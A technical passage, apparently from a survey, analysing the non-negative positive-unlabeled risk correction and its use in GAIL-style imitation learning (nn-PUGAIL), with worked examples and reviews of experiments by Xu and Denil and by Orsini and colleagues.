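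Kato and Teshima found that c does not have to be exact, but a value far too small was harmful, as the effect of a low η would suggest. They got similar results with and without the reverse step.

### Too little pressure on the negatives

The limit can be used to detect an impossible estimate, but not to identify the scores that caused it. Xie and colleagues argue that both the unbiased and the corrected risk penalise negatives too weakly, because the subtracted loss from easy labelled positives can outweigh the loss on the unlabelled data.

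Suppose the diagnosed patients are the obvious cases and score 0.99, while undiagnosed diabetics score 0.9 and healthy patients 0.3. The healthy patients' scores are too high, and the true error on negatives is 0.285. But r is 0.746 − 0.921, or −0.175. A plain maximum sets the error on negatives to zero and so does nothing to lower the healthy patients' scores, while a reverse step would raise them.

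Their remedy averages the scores over the unlabeled batch before computing the loss, −log(1 − |average score − μ|), where μ is the expected share of positives. This way, no single unlabeled patient has to count as negative. Like the non-negative limit, however, it only sets how many patients should score highly, and the network still has to learn which ones.

Xie and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, hiding four shares of the positives in the unlabeled data for each. Their loss had the best or tied-best average in most of the 20 comparisons. Surprisingly, the unbiased risk beat the corrected one in 16 of them. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the positives hidden, accuracy was 85.3% with the unbiased risk, 83.7% with the corrected risk and 86.1% with their loss.

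The apparent contradiction with the 2017 results comes from the much larger amount of labelled data. Hiding 20% of the positives left the other 80% labelled, which is about 24,000 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,000 in the earlier experiments. Memorising that many is much harder, so the correction had less to correct. The result is a good reason not to use the correction by default when labelled positives are plentiful, but it is little evidence of the correction's value when they are scarce.

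Other remedies reweight individual examples. *Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning via Noise Negative Sample Self-correction* (2023) adjusts the weights during training according to how hard each example is, which reduces overfitting to hidden positives labelled as negative. Zavitsanos and Paliouras keep the non-negative limit but compute the risk with the focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies confidently and correctly. They designed this method for data such as fraud records, where positives are rare and the many easy negatives would otherwise dominate the loss. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* describes cutting the risk off at zero as ad hoc and proposes a smoother substitute.

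### Where the correction stands in recent comparisons

Wang and colleagues benchmarked 17 methods. They chose settings using only positive and unlabeled data, whereas many earlier papers relied on validation sets with labeled negatives. The table gives test accuracy for two ways of dividing each image collection into positives and negatives. "Repaired" means the labeled positives have been returned to the unlabeled batches.

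| Dataset | Unbiased | Corrected | Unbiased, repaired | Corrected, repaired | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, first division | 80.2% | 82.0% | 85.9% | 85.5% | Dist-PU, repaired, 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, second division | 66.2% | 74.3% | 77.2% | 77.7% | PUSB, repaired, 79.1% |
| ImageNette, first division | 71.1% | 75.6% | 75.0% | 76.5% | P3MIX-C, 78.8% |
| ImageNette, second division | 60.4% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 74.4% | CVIR, 76.6% |

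The correction adds between 2 and 9 percentage points without the repair, and between −0.4 and 1.9 with it. The likely reason is that the assumed η is too high without the repair, which can make the unbiased risk negative even for a sound classifier. The non-negative limit reduces the resulting harm, so it would help less once the repair removes the error in η.

A different method performed best in each row, and Wang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case and that some early, simple ones still perform well. The repaired version of the corrected risk was always within about 2.5 points of the best result. It also remains a standard baseline. *Partial AUC Maximization from Positive-unlabeled Data* (2026) describes it as widely used, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) uses it with the absolute value to prevent overfitting.

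## The corrected risk inside GAIL

Xu and Denil bring the non-negative correction into GAIL by changing what the discriminator's two classes represent. They treat demonstrations as labeled positives (examples of success) and rollouts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. The rollouts come from a replay buffer, so they include some from earlier versions of the policy. The discriminator takes single states without actions, and the policy still receives the reward −log(1 − D(s)).

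### The objective and the algorithm

Putting the cross-entropy losses into the unbiased PU risk, with the expert's states as positives and the policy's as unlabeled data, gives the PUGAIL objective:

η E_e[−log D(s)] + E_π[−log(1 − D(s))] − η E_e[−log(1 − D(s))].

The last two terms together estimate the discriminator's error on failures. Call them N. The non-negative version, nn-PUGAIL, puts a lower limit on N and minimises

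η E_e[−log D(s)] + max(−β, N).

The loss −log(1 − D(s)) is the same expression as the policy's reward, so N is the average reward of the rollouts minus η times the average reward the demonstrations would receive. If η is 0.5 and the slack β is 0, N falls below the limit when the rollouts' average reward is less than half of what the demonstrations would receive.

Dividing by −η turns this into an objective that D maximises, which is easier to compare with GAIL's:

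- GAIL: E_e[log D] + E_π[log(1 − D)]
- nn-PUGAIL: E_e[log D] + min(β/η, (1/η) E_π[log(1 − D)] − E_e[log(1 − D)])

While the limit is inactive, the new objective is GAIL's objective with rollouts weighted by 1/η and an extra term that keeps growing as D approaches 1 on the demonstrations.

Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of demonstration states and a batch of transitions (state, action, next state) from the replay buffer.
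2. Compute N on the two batches.
3. If N is at least −β, take an ordinary step, which lowers the whole PU risk.
4. If N is below −β, take a reverse step, which raises N and ignores the first term of the objective.
5. Give each transition the reward −log(1 − D), computed on its next state with the updated D.
6. Improve the policy with these transitions and rewards.

Step 5 recomputes the reward each time, so old experience gets up-to-date scores. Unlike the algorithm of Kiryo and colleagues, this one has no factor γ to shrink the reverse step.

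The formulas above follow the version published in 2020. In the 2019 preprint, Xu and Denil state the general risk correctly, but the written-out objective after it swaps the expert and policy averages inside the maximum. It also omits the minus signs that make the logarithmic losses positive, so the limit at zero makes no sense. In *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN*, which applies the same idea to image generators, the discriminator maximises an objective that contains a maximum where it needs a minimum. With that formula, the discriminator would ignore the generated images in healthy batches and still be trained to memorise in unhealthy ones. Anyone implementing either method should start from the loss form, with all losses positive.

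### What the relabelling does on its own

nn-PUGAIL makes two separate changes to GAIL, the relabelling and the limit. Xu and Denil don't work out the ideal discriminator for their objective, so the analysis here and in the rest of this section is not theirs, except where the text attributes a point to them.

Suppose that p_e and p_π are known exactly and that D can take any value at each state. Without the limit, the best D at a state s minimises

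−η p_e(s) log D − (p_π(s) − η p_e(s)) log(1 − D).

If p_π(s) is greater than η p_e(s), both weights are positive. Setting the derivative to zero, as for GAIL, gives

D*(s) = η p_e(s)/p_π(s) = ηw(s),

where w is the density ratio. GAIL's ideal discriminator gives w/(1 + w). Both formulas increase with w, so they rank states in the same order wherever ηw is below 1. If ηw is greater than 1, the second weight is negative. The loss then falls without limit as D approaches 1, and the ranking among such states is lost because they all have the same best score.

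*On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* proves an equivalent result for images. The theorem assumes that the generated images are a mixture containing a share η of realistic ones, so ηw never exceeds 1. If the generator matches the data perfectly, D equals η everywhere instead of 1/2.

The two rankings agree, but the rewards differ. The table uses η = 0.5.

| Density ratio w | GAIL's ideal D | GAIL's reward | PUGAIL's ideal D | PUGAIL's reward |
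| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.39 |
| 1.9 | 0.66 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 3.00 |

Relabelling makes the reward steeper for states that the policy visits too rarely and flatter for states far from the expert's behaviour. When w is small, GAIL's reward is about w and PUGAIL's is about ηw. So if the problem is that all rollouts get nearly the same low reward, relabelling alone makes it slightly worse.

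The reward grows without limit as ηw approaches 1. In Xu and Denil's setup, the value network could only represent returns between 0 and 100, with rewards discounted by 1% per step. A constant reward of 1 per step, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63, would bring the return close to 100 over a 400-step episode, so much higher rewards would probably have had little further effect.

The formula also shows that the relabelling can help only with successes that resemble the expert's. Xu and Denil say that the discriminator now separates success from failure instead of expert from policy, but it learns what success looks like only from the demonstrations. In the earlier obstacle example, the right-hand route leads through states where p_e is zero, so ηw is zero too, and PUGAIL's ideal discriminator scores the route no higher than GAIL's does.

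### What the limit does

The limit compares two averages, so two small batches can show how it works. Let η be 0.5 and β be 0. In the first batch, D assigns 0.6 to every demonstration state and 0.4 to every rollout state. In the second, it assigns 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. The last two rows of the table assume that each group's raw outputs (before conversion to probabilities) move by exactly the amount of the push.

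| | First batch | Second batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward of demonstrations | 0.916 | 2.996 |
| Average reward of rollouts | 0.511 | 0.051 |
| N | 0.511 − 0.458 = +0.053 | 0.051 − 1.498 = −1.447 |
| Step taken | ordinary | reverse |
| Push on demonstrations' raw outputs | up 0.50 | down 0.475 |
| Push on rollouts' raw outputs | down 0.40 | up 0.05 |
| Demonstrations' reward afterwards | 1.245 | 2.551 |
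| Rollouts' reward afterwards | 0.369 | 0.054 |

The ordinary step moves the two groups apart and lowers the rollouts' average reward. That is harmless if the reward falls less for the better rollouts than for the others.

In the reverse step, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call "defitting", nearly all of the change comes from the demonstrations' scores. The push on a rollout state is proportional to its score, so a score of 0.05 hardly moves. If the two groups could keep moving independently, it would take about 14 steps of this size to bring N back above zero. The demonstrations would then have fallen to 0.23, and the rollouts would have risen to only 0.13. The reverse step is therefore a slow way to correct a discriminator that has already memorised its demonstrations.

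The correction is better at preventing the discriminator from overfitting. If training starts with every score at 0.5, ordinary steps reach the limit when the demonstrations score about 0.63 and the rollouts about 0.39, far from the scores in the second batch.

The unbiased version has no such protection. On the second batch, GAIL would push the discriminator's raw outputs on the demonstrations up by only 0.05, because they are already close to their target, while PUGAIL would push them up by 0.50. Relabelling without the limit therefore pushes the discriminator harder towards memorising than GAIL does.

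Once N reaches the limit, ordinary and reverse steps alternate. A reverse step undoes the part of an ordinary step that lowers N, so the two nearly cancel. What remains is a push of η(1 − D) that raises the demonstrations' scores, and it gets weaker as they approach 1. The rollouts then have to follow. If all of them have the same score, the limit with β = 0 requires

D(rollouts) ≥ 1 − (1 − D(demonstrations))^η.

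With η at 0.5, if the discriminator scores demonstrations at 0.75, it must score rollouts at 0.50 or above, and if it scores demonstrations at 0.99, it must score rollouts at 0.90 or above. The limit therefore restricts the ratio between the two average rewards but not their absolute size. It also does not constrain how the reward varies across rollouts, and the policy can learn only from that variation.

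### An early policy breaks the mixture identity

The derivation of the PU risk relies on the mixture identity,

p_π(s) = η p_e(s) + (1 − η) p_n(s),

where p_n describes the failures. No frequency can be negative, so this requires p_π(s) to be at least η p_e(s) at every state. In other words, the expert may not visit any state more than 1/η times as often as the policy does, which is the same kind of bound on the density ratio as in Kato and Teshima's correction. Xu and Denil used values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7 for η on their three tasks, which allow ratios of up to 4, 2 and about 1.4.

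An early policy will hardly ever satisfy this. Suppose an expert spends 60% of its time steps reaching for a block and 40% holding it in the air. The policy reaches for the block 95% of the time and holds it 5% of the time. With η at 0.5, the identity gives the following frequencies for the failures:

- reaching: (0.95 − 0.5 × 0.60)/0.5 = 130%
- holding: (0.05 − 0.5 × 0.40)/0.5 = −30%

No set of failures has these frequencies. The calculation used exact frequencies, so more data would not help. The largest η that works here is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125.

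A negative N is then no longer evidence of overfitting. GAIL's ideal discriminator, computed from the exact frequencies, gives a reward of 0.490 for reaching and 2.197 for holding. N weights these by p_π − η p_e, which is 0.65 for reaching and −0.15 for holding:

N = 0.65 × 0.490 − 0.15 × 2.197 = −0.011.

This discriminator has memorised nothing, and a reverse step would still act on it.

The limit does little harm in the example. It requires reaching to earn at least 0.15/0.65, or 23%, of the reward for holding, so the policy can still learn that holding the block is better. The limit is tighter for a policy that shares no states with the expert. All its rollouts are failures, yet with η at 0.5 they must earn at least half as much as the demonstrations on average. At this stage GAIL's labels are right and the assumed 50% success rate is wrong, because, as Żołna and colleagues note, the agent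 always fails.

The effect could also be useful, because keeping the average rollout reward up guards against early saturation, where a poor policy is so easy to recognise that all its rollouts score close to zero. In this role, though, the limit is a general-purpose restraint on the discriminator and can no longer be justified as the correction of an impossible estimate. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) describes the assumption behind the method more loosely, as the agent producing diverse behaviour during training. The method needs the policy to visit all of the expert's states often enough, which diverse behaviour alone does not guarantee.

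One could make the identity hold by mixing demonstrations into the unlabeled batch, so that they make up a share η of it. This resembles the repair that Wang and colleagues used for ordinary PU data. Here it would defeat the purpose. The loss on the unlabeled batch would be η E_e[−log(1 − D)] + (1 − η) E_π[−log(1 − D)], and subtracting the usual term would leave

N = (1 − η) E_π[−log(1 − D)].

If both terms use the same demonstrations, N cannot be negative, and every rollout again counts as a failure. When η is 0.5, the resulting loss is half of GAIL's loss.

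### A class prior that should rise

As the policy improves, more of its states resemble the expert's. Xu and Denil say that η should therefore rise during training, but they keep it fixed and choose a value for each task by search. They acknowledge in their preprint that a fixed value is "not a strictly correct thing to do".

In the block example, suppose the policy gradually learns to hold the block for longer. The PUGAIL columns use a fixed η of 0.5.

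| Policy's time spent holding | Largest valid η | GAIL's ideal D, reaching / holding | PUGAIL's ideal D, reaching / holding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.39 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.46 / 0.57 | 0.43 / 0.67 |
| 40% | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

A fixed η of 0.5 is too high at first, so reverse steps act on sound discriminators. It is exactly right at 20% and too low afterwards, when the false negatives return. In the last row, the policy matches the expert, but the PU risk still treats half of its states as failures. The ideal discriminator then has a risk of 0.69, while one that recognised the recordings could bring its training risk close to zero. The discriminator therefore again has an incentive to memorise, at the point where Xu and Denil themselves argue that GAIL goes wrong.

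Strictly, η should describe the replay buffer, not the current policy. If the buffer keeps everything and the policy's share of successful states rises linearly from zero, the buffer's share is always half the policy's current share. A large buffer therefore makes η change more slowly, but it describes the current policy less well. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found that the largest possible buffer was best for drawing the discriminator's negative examples, though they weren't testing this explanation.

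Xu and Denil suggest a schedule for η or a running estimate of it. A schedule is simple, but someone has to guess how fast the policy will improve. *On Positive-Unlabeled Classification in GAN* compares four choices on small photographs of cats:

- rising smoothly from 0.1 to 0.7
- rising from 0.3 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, one every 10,000 iterations
- fixed at 0.3
- fixed at 0.5

The quick rise gave the worst average image quality. The smooth rise did better and was fairly stable later on, and the fixed value of 0.3 was stable and competitive. The fixed value of 0.5 was the worst at the start, which the paper attributes to too few realistic images, but it produced the best images at the end, with large fluctuations in between. These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and they concern image generators rather than policies. Still, they give some support to the idea that a value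 can be wrong early and good later, but not to the idea that any rising schedule beats a fixed value.

*A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows why η can't be estimated during training by minimising the risk itself. If training can also choose η, it can set η to 1 and score every state close to 1. The positives then have almost no loss, N is zero because positive and unlabeled states score alike, and the total risk approaches zero. Held-out data don't help, because the same choice minimises the risk on them too. A separate estimator such as Best Bin Estimation avoids this problem, but it needs held-out demonstrations and would have to be rerun repeatedly as the policy changes.

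*Positive-Unlabeled Classification under Class-Prior Shift* (2021) handles a changing class prior by estimating the density ratio, so the result doesn't depend on one assumed prior. This suits problems where only the class proportions change, as when a disease becomes more common but looks the same. In GAIL, the failures also change, from mostly wild movements early in training to near misses once the policy is competent, so an old density ratio soon becomes out of date whatever the value of η.

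The problem is milder when the unlabeled data are fixed, because the right η doesn't drift during training. *Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) trains a policy from a few expert demonstrations and a larger collection of mixed quality, without interacting with the environment. It trains its discriminator with the non-negative risk, using the collection as the unlabeled set. The right η is still unknown, and the method treats it as a hyperparameter.

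### Successes that look different

The mixture identity also requires the policy's successes to look like the expert's. In the earlier example, the demonstrations were recorded in sunlight and the policy practises under lamps. If the discriminator takes camera images as input, no state appears in both the demonstrations and the policy's data. This means p_π is zero at every demonstration state, so no η above zero satisfies the identity, even for a policy that succeeds every time.

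The ideal discriminator then scores every demonstration 1 and every rollout 0, whether it is trained with GAIL's loss or the unbiased PU risk. The limit rules out these scores because they would put N far below zero. But the discriminator can satisfy the limit by giving all rollouts the same higher score. With η at 0.5 and the demonstrations at 0.95, a score of 0.78 for every rollout is enough. The lighting still determines the score, so all rollouts get the same reward and the policy still has no differences to learn from.

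The non-negative limit doesn't target lighting directly the way TRAIL's constraining sets do. If the network relies less on lighting and more on the block's position, that is because of how the network generalises.

### Why the minimum is not enough

Minimizing the corrected risk doesn't guarantee a good discriminator, because useless discriminators can have a risk arbitrarily close to zero. Let β = 0, and suppose there is a set of states A for which P_π(A) < η P_e(A), where P_π(A) and P_e(A) are the shares of their time that the policy and the expert spend in A.

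1. Give every expert state outside A a score of 1 − δ, where δ is tiny. Give the states that only the policy visits any scores below some fixed value under 1.
2. Give the states in A a score of 1 − e^(−K), so that each has a reward of K.
3. The states in A contribute K(P_π(A) − η P_e(A)) to N. This is negative, and it becomes as negative as one likes as K grows. Everything else in N stays the same.
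4. Raise K until N is below zero and the states in A score at least 1 − δ. The limit replaces N with zero.
5. The remaining term, η E_e[−log D], is at most −η log(1 − δ), or about ηδ.

With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.001, the corrected risk is at most about 0.0005. D is correctly close to 1 on all expert states, but step 1 allowed any scores for states that only the policy visits. A rollout in which the robot knocks the block off the table could score 0.99 or 0.01 without changing the result.

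This argument used exact frequencies, so it applies early in training even with unlimited data. With a finite dataset, it applies throughout training. Rollouts almost never reproduce a recorded state exactly, so the recorded states can serve as A.

A more ordinary example shows what still depends on the rest of training. Suppose η is again 0.5, half of the rollouts succeed, and the network recognises its demonstrations and scores them 0.95.

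| What D responds to in the rollouts | Successful rollouts | Failed rollouts | N | Corrected risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Failure | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.026 |
| Nothing, after memorising freely | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.447 | 0.026 |

All four discriminators have the same corrected risk, but the policy would learn the task only from the first. It would learn nothing from the second or fourth, and the third would train it to fail.

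The update rule treats the last discriminator differently from the others. Its N is far below zero, so the algorithm takes reverse steps and moves away from it, even though its corrected risk is no higher than theirs.

The first three rows all sit exactly at the limit, where the update rule gives no general reason to prefer the first. As in the diabetes example, only the network's tendency to score similar inputs alike favours it. If the network instead recognises the demonstrations by their lighting or by details of individual recordings, it may well end up in the second row. Xu and Denil acknowledge this in their preprint, describing the PU objective as a regulariser that encourages the classifier to label some share of the rollouts positive. Which rollouts it labels positive, they say, depends on the classifier's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some patterns over others.

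Their discriminator also trained on randomly altered images, used dropout, and had a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the policy's, so this preference didn't depend entirely on the architecture. Orsini and colleagues likewise found that the PU loss worked much better with very low discriminator learning rates, the best being 0.000001. Among the regularisation methods they tested, very low rates also worked much better with a bonus for uncertain outputs and with no regularisation at all, but not with methods that alter the network or constrain its weights or gradients. They suspect that slow learning acts as a regulariser when nothing inside the network does. That fits the analysis here, since the PU loss restrains the average scores, while which rollouts get high scores depends on the network and how slowly it learns.

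## What the experiments show

Only experiments can show whether the network gives high scores to the right rollouts. Xu and Denil ran the original tests on three simulated tasks. In *walker*, a two-legged figure must walk forward. In *lifting*, a robot arm must pick up a toy banana from a tray that also holds three coloured blocks. In *stacking*, the same arm must put the red block on top of the blue one.

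Trained policies, rather than people, supplied the expert demonstrations, with 50 for walker, 50 for lifting and 200 for stacking. On the arm tasks, the discriminator received only two small camera images, while the policy received exact positions and velocities. The policy therefore didn't have to learn to interpret images, which makes it easier to trace a failure to the reward.

Xu and Denil compared four methods, with five runs of each:

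- GAIL as Ho and Ermon described it
- GAIL with augmentation, meaning that the discriminator trains on randomly flipped, cropped and recoloured images
- PUGAIL with the same augmentation
- nn-PUGAIL with the same augmentation

On the walker task, every method came close to the expert, so the results do little to show which is better. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and the policy learned nothing. Augmented GAIL learned, but nn-PUGAIL learned much faster, reached a higher peak and came close to the expert. On stacking, augmented GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps, or 25,000 episodes. On this task, nn-PUGAIL fell short of the expert but peaked far above GAIL.

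These are peak results. Xu and Denil acknowledge that nn-PUGAIL's performance on the arm tasks eventually levels off and declines, and someone who has only demonstrations has no score for detecting the decline. Xu and Denil suspect that the limit works less well here than in ordinary PU learning because the rollouts keep changing. The fixed η may also be a cause, since it becomes too low as the policy improves, but they didn't test this by varying η during a run.

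It is also hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the limit. Xu and Denil plot learning curves for PUGAIL but don't compare it with nn-PUGAIL in the text. They report nn-PUGAIL only with augmentation, and even plain GAIL learned the lifting task once augmentation was added, though not without it.

### Scores on fresh demonstrations

The most direct evidence for the correction comes from a held-out test on lifting, with η set to 0.5. During training, Xu and Denil tracked the share of states that each discriminator classified as successes.

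| States | GAIL | nn-PUGAIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training demonstrations | successes throughout | 100% |
| Held-out demonstrations | share falls as training goes on | 100% |
| Held-out failures | near 0% | near 0% |

GAIL's discriminator overfitted by the definition used here, and nn-PUGAIL's did not. This result is more informative than the difference in returns, which could have many causes.

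The last row suggests that the discriminator did not satisfy the limit by scoring all rollouts alike, since it would then probably have classified many of the failures as successes too. However, Xu and Denil don't describe the failures. If the arm never came near the banana in those recordings, they were easy to reject, and the result shows little about how the discriminator scored near misses.

The share of rollouts that nn-PUGAIL classified as successes rose as the policy improved and ended near η, at about 50%. Xu and Denil present this as a correct estimate of the class prior, but the limit alone could produce the same figure. Suppose D gives each rollout state either the demonstrations' score or zero. With η at 0.5 and β at 0, the limit then requires at least half of the rollout states to get the demonstrations' score, whatever the policy does. Counting the actual successes in the replay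 buffer would have shown whether 50% was right.

### Choosing η in practice

For the lifting task, Xu and Denil also trained nn-PUGAIL with several values of η. At the end of each run, they measured the discriminator's average score on held-out demonstrations and on held-out failures. The discriminator scored both groups as failures when η was low and as successes when η was high. It scored both groups correctly at η = 0.5, which also gave the best policy.

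Xu and Denil set η to 0.25 for walker and 0.7 for stacking. These values are hard to interpret as success rates, because every method nearly matched the expert on walker, which had the lowest η, while nn-PUGAIL never did on stacking, which had the highest. They seem to have tuned η to control how strongly the discriminator is restrained. A higher η makes the limit stricter, and the hardest task may have needed the most restraint. Xu and Denil say that the best value depends on both the task and the number of demonstrations, so a value that works on one problem may need to be adjusted for another.

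The search for η also requires information that imitation learning is supposed to do without. Comparing policies requires a true reward, and comparing discriminator scores in this way requires recordings labeled as failures. Failure labels are easier to get, since a person can watch a few dozen rollouts and mark the bad ones. A small set of marked failures might therefore be enough to choose η, though the experiment covers only one task.

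### Different blocks in the tray

In another lifting test, the demonstrations showed cubes beside the banana, while the policy practised with longer blocks measuring 4 × 4 × 8 cm. The blocks are irrelevant to the task, but a discriminator could use the difference in shape to identify every expert image.

nn-PUGAIL outperformed GAIL here as well. This is somewhat surprising because, as with lighting, the limit doesn't stop the discriminator from relying on block shape alone. The result suggests that nn-PUGAIL's discriminator continued to respond to the banana or the gripper too. By making it costly to score all rollouts low, the limit may have left room for other features to affect the score. Xu and Denil report only the policies' returns for this test, so they don't show which features the discriminators used. The difference was also small. Nothing here tests the limit against something as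 conspicuous as the recoloured gripper in the TRAIL experiments.

Xu and Denil also use the PU classifier to stop a policy from exploiting a learned reward. They train a network to predict rewards from trajectories labelled with the true reward, but the policy finds states where the prediction is too high. On lifting, for example, it dropped the banana while the gripper was out of the camera's view and still got a high predicted reward. To prevent this, they train the classifier with the labelled states as positives and the policy's own states as unlabeled data. The policy receives the predicted reward only where D exceeds 0.5, and zero elsewhere. With the non-negative limit, the policy did about as well on lifting as one trained on the true reward. The other methods all performed similarly, apparently including the PU classifier without the limit. If so, this is the paper's clearest sign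 that the limit itself helps. On stacking, a classifier that labelled all the policy's states negative began well but deteriorated, while the non-negative version reached optimal performance.

### The 2021 comparison of regularisers

Xu and Denil compared their method only with GAIL. Orsini and colleagues, at Google, compared the PUGAIL loss with six other ways of regularising the discriminator, in a study that trained more than 500,000 agents. They used ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, and kept only every twentieth state-action pair. Five of the tasks were simulated locomotion. The other five, from a collection called Adroit, used a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each appeared twice, once with demonstrations from a trained policy and once with demonstrations from a person.

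The six alternatives work as follows.

- A gradient penalty measures how steeply the discriminator's raw output changes at points between expert and policy samples. It adds a cost when the steepness differs from a target, usually 0 or 1.
- Spectral normalisation divides each layer's weights by the most that the layer can stretch an input. Moving the input by some distance then changes the raw output by at most that distance.
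- Dropout sets a random share of the inputs and hidden units to zero at each update, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropping 50% of inputs and 75% of hidden units worked best.
- Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each update. The best strength was far higher than is usual in supervised learning.
- Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of an expert sample and a policy sample. A blend that is 70% expert gets the label 0.7.
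- An entropy bonus rewards the discriminator for uncertain outputs, which pulls D towards 1/2.

Spectral normalisation directly restricts how the discriminator can memorise individual states. For the discriminator to score a recorded state 0.95 and a rollout state 0.05, its raw outputs must differ by 5.9. With spectral normalisation, the two states must then be at least 5.9 apart (in standard deviations, if the inputs are normalised). The non-negative limit does not restrict how much the outputs for neighbouring states can differ in this way.

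Orsini and colleagues randomly drew more than 40 settings for each agent in their main experiment, including the regulariser, learning rates and network sizes. They compared the 95th percentile of performance for each regulariser, which is roughly what a practitioner could expect after trying 13 random configurations. They measured performance as the average return over all of training, so a method scored well only if it learned quickly and didn't collapse later.

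Spectral normalisation did best overall, and gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay tied only slightly behind it. This surprised Orsini and colleagues, who hadn't seen dropout or weight decay used in adversarial imitation before. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest locomotion tasks, contrary to an earlier conclusion that learning from a replay buffer requires a gradient penalty. It mattered more on the humanoid and hand tasks.

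PUGAIL was in the weaker group, along with the entropy bonus and no regularisation, partly because it needs a very low discriminator learning rate. It did best at the lowest of the six rates in the main experiment, and a further sweep with even lower rates brought no improvement. Only about one in six random configurations used the best rate, so Orsini and colleagues say that the gap between PUGAIL and the stronger group may be smaller than it looks.

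A second comparison removed some of this disadvantage. Orsini and colleagues fixed most settings at the best values from the main experiment, then chose the discriminator's learning rate and the input normalisation separately for each regulariser and task. They averaged the results of 30 runs for each combination. Spectral normalisation was again among the best regularisers on every task where regularisation helped, except the two with human demonstrations, where PUGAIL did better.

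This exception is important because human demonstrations are probably closer to what most users of imitation learning have. People pause to think, and the demonstrators in these recordings could stop whenever they considered the task done, while the policy always had to act for 200 steps. The policy may therefore be unable to match how often the demonstrator visited each state. Orsini and colleagues also suspect that some of the hammer demonstrations are failures. They found that human data required more regularisation, smaller discriminators and lower learning rates, which suggests that discriminators overfit human quirks more easily than those of a trained policy.

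Still, there were only two tasks, and results on each varied widely. On the human door task, 90% of the agents in the main experiment finished with at most 0.25 times the demonstrator's score, while the best finished with 3.7 times that score. On the human hammer task, 90% finished with at most 0.46 times the demonstrator's score, and the best with 5.6 times. Scores higher than the demonstrator's do not mean better imitation, because the simulator's reward differed from the demonstrators' own goal. For example, a person might stop when the door was nearly open, while the simulator gave the most reward for opening it fully.

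### Bounded and unbounded PUGAIL

In the study's most important result for the non-negative correction, "unbounded" PUGAIL did much better than the "bounded" version on the Adroit tasks, while the bounded version did better on locomotion. The paper doesn't define the two terms, but its appendix gives the same loss as nn-PUGAIL's, with a limit at −β. Orsini and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.7 and infinity. When β is infinite, the limit never applies and the loss is the ordinary unbiased PU risk. "Unbounded" almost certainly refers to this setting, which is PUGAIL in this report's terms, and "bounded" to the other two, which are forms of nn-PUGAIL.

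β is also listed as infinite for the second comparison, so the PUGAIL that beat spectral normalisation on human data seems to have had no non-negative limit. The result supports treating rollouts as unlabeled, but it is not evidence for the correction. The version with the limit showed its advantage on the locomotion tasks, four of which hardly needed regularisation.

This is unexpected, because the PU risk without the limit encourages memorising more strongly than GAIL's loss does. The low learning rate may explain why omitting the limit did so little harm. Orsini and colleagues trained the discriminators with Adam, which typically moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. At a rate of 0.000001, 100,000 updates would move a weight by at most about 0.1. A discriminator that learns this slowly may not have time to memorise much. Early stopping, which also limits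 how much a model learns, made the unbiased risk competitive on ordinary PU benchmarks.

The reward function may also have helped. All methods in the second comparison used the AIRL reward, log D − log(1 − D). PUGAIL's ideal discriminator is D = ηw wherever ηw is below 1, so for small w this reward is close to log w + log η. A tenfold increase in w raises the reward by about 2.3, as it does with GAIL's ideal discriminator. With the AIRL reward, relabelling therefore doesn't flatten the rewards for poor rollouts as it otherwise would.

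The bounded version may also differ from Xu and Denil's algorithm. The appendix calls β a "clipping threshold" and doesn't mention a reverse step. If the program minimises the loss as printed, it uses the plain maximum, which doesn't bring the two groups' scores back together. The poor results on Adroit may therefore be evidence against clipping the loss but not against the reverse step.

The middle setting, with η and β both at 0.7, was also quite permissive. The rollouts' reward can fall to zero before the limit takes effect, as long as the demonstrations' average reward would be no more than 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Results for "bounded" PUGAIL combine this setting with the much stricter one at β = 0.

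An η of 0.7 worked well on most tasks. The study tried only 0.25, 0.5 and 0.7, the values Xu and Denil had used on their three tasks, so the best value may be higher. When β is infinite, η no longer sets a limit and only determines how much weight the demonstrations get relative to the rollouts, so an η that works well for this unbounded version may not work well for nn-PUGAIL.

### When a high return says little about the discriminator

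In five of the ten tasks, good behaviour makes episodes last longer, because an episode ends early if the robot falls or drops the pen. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it favours long episodes even if D is useless. Orsini and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding an absorbing state, an artificial state that an episode enters when it ends and never leaves. The discriminator scores this state too, so ending early no longer cuts off the reward.

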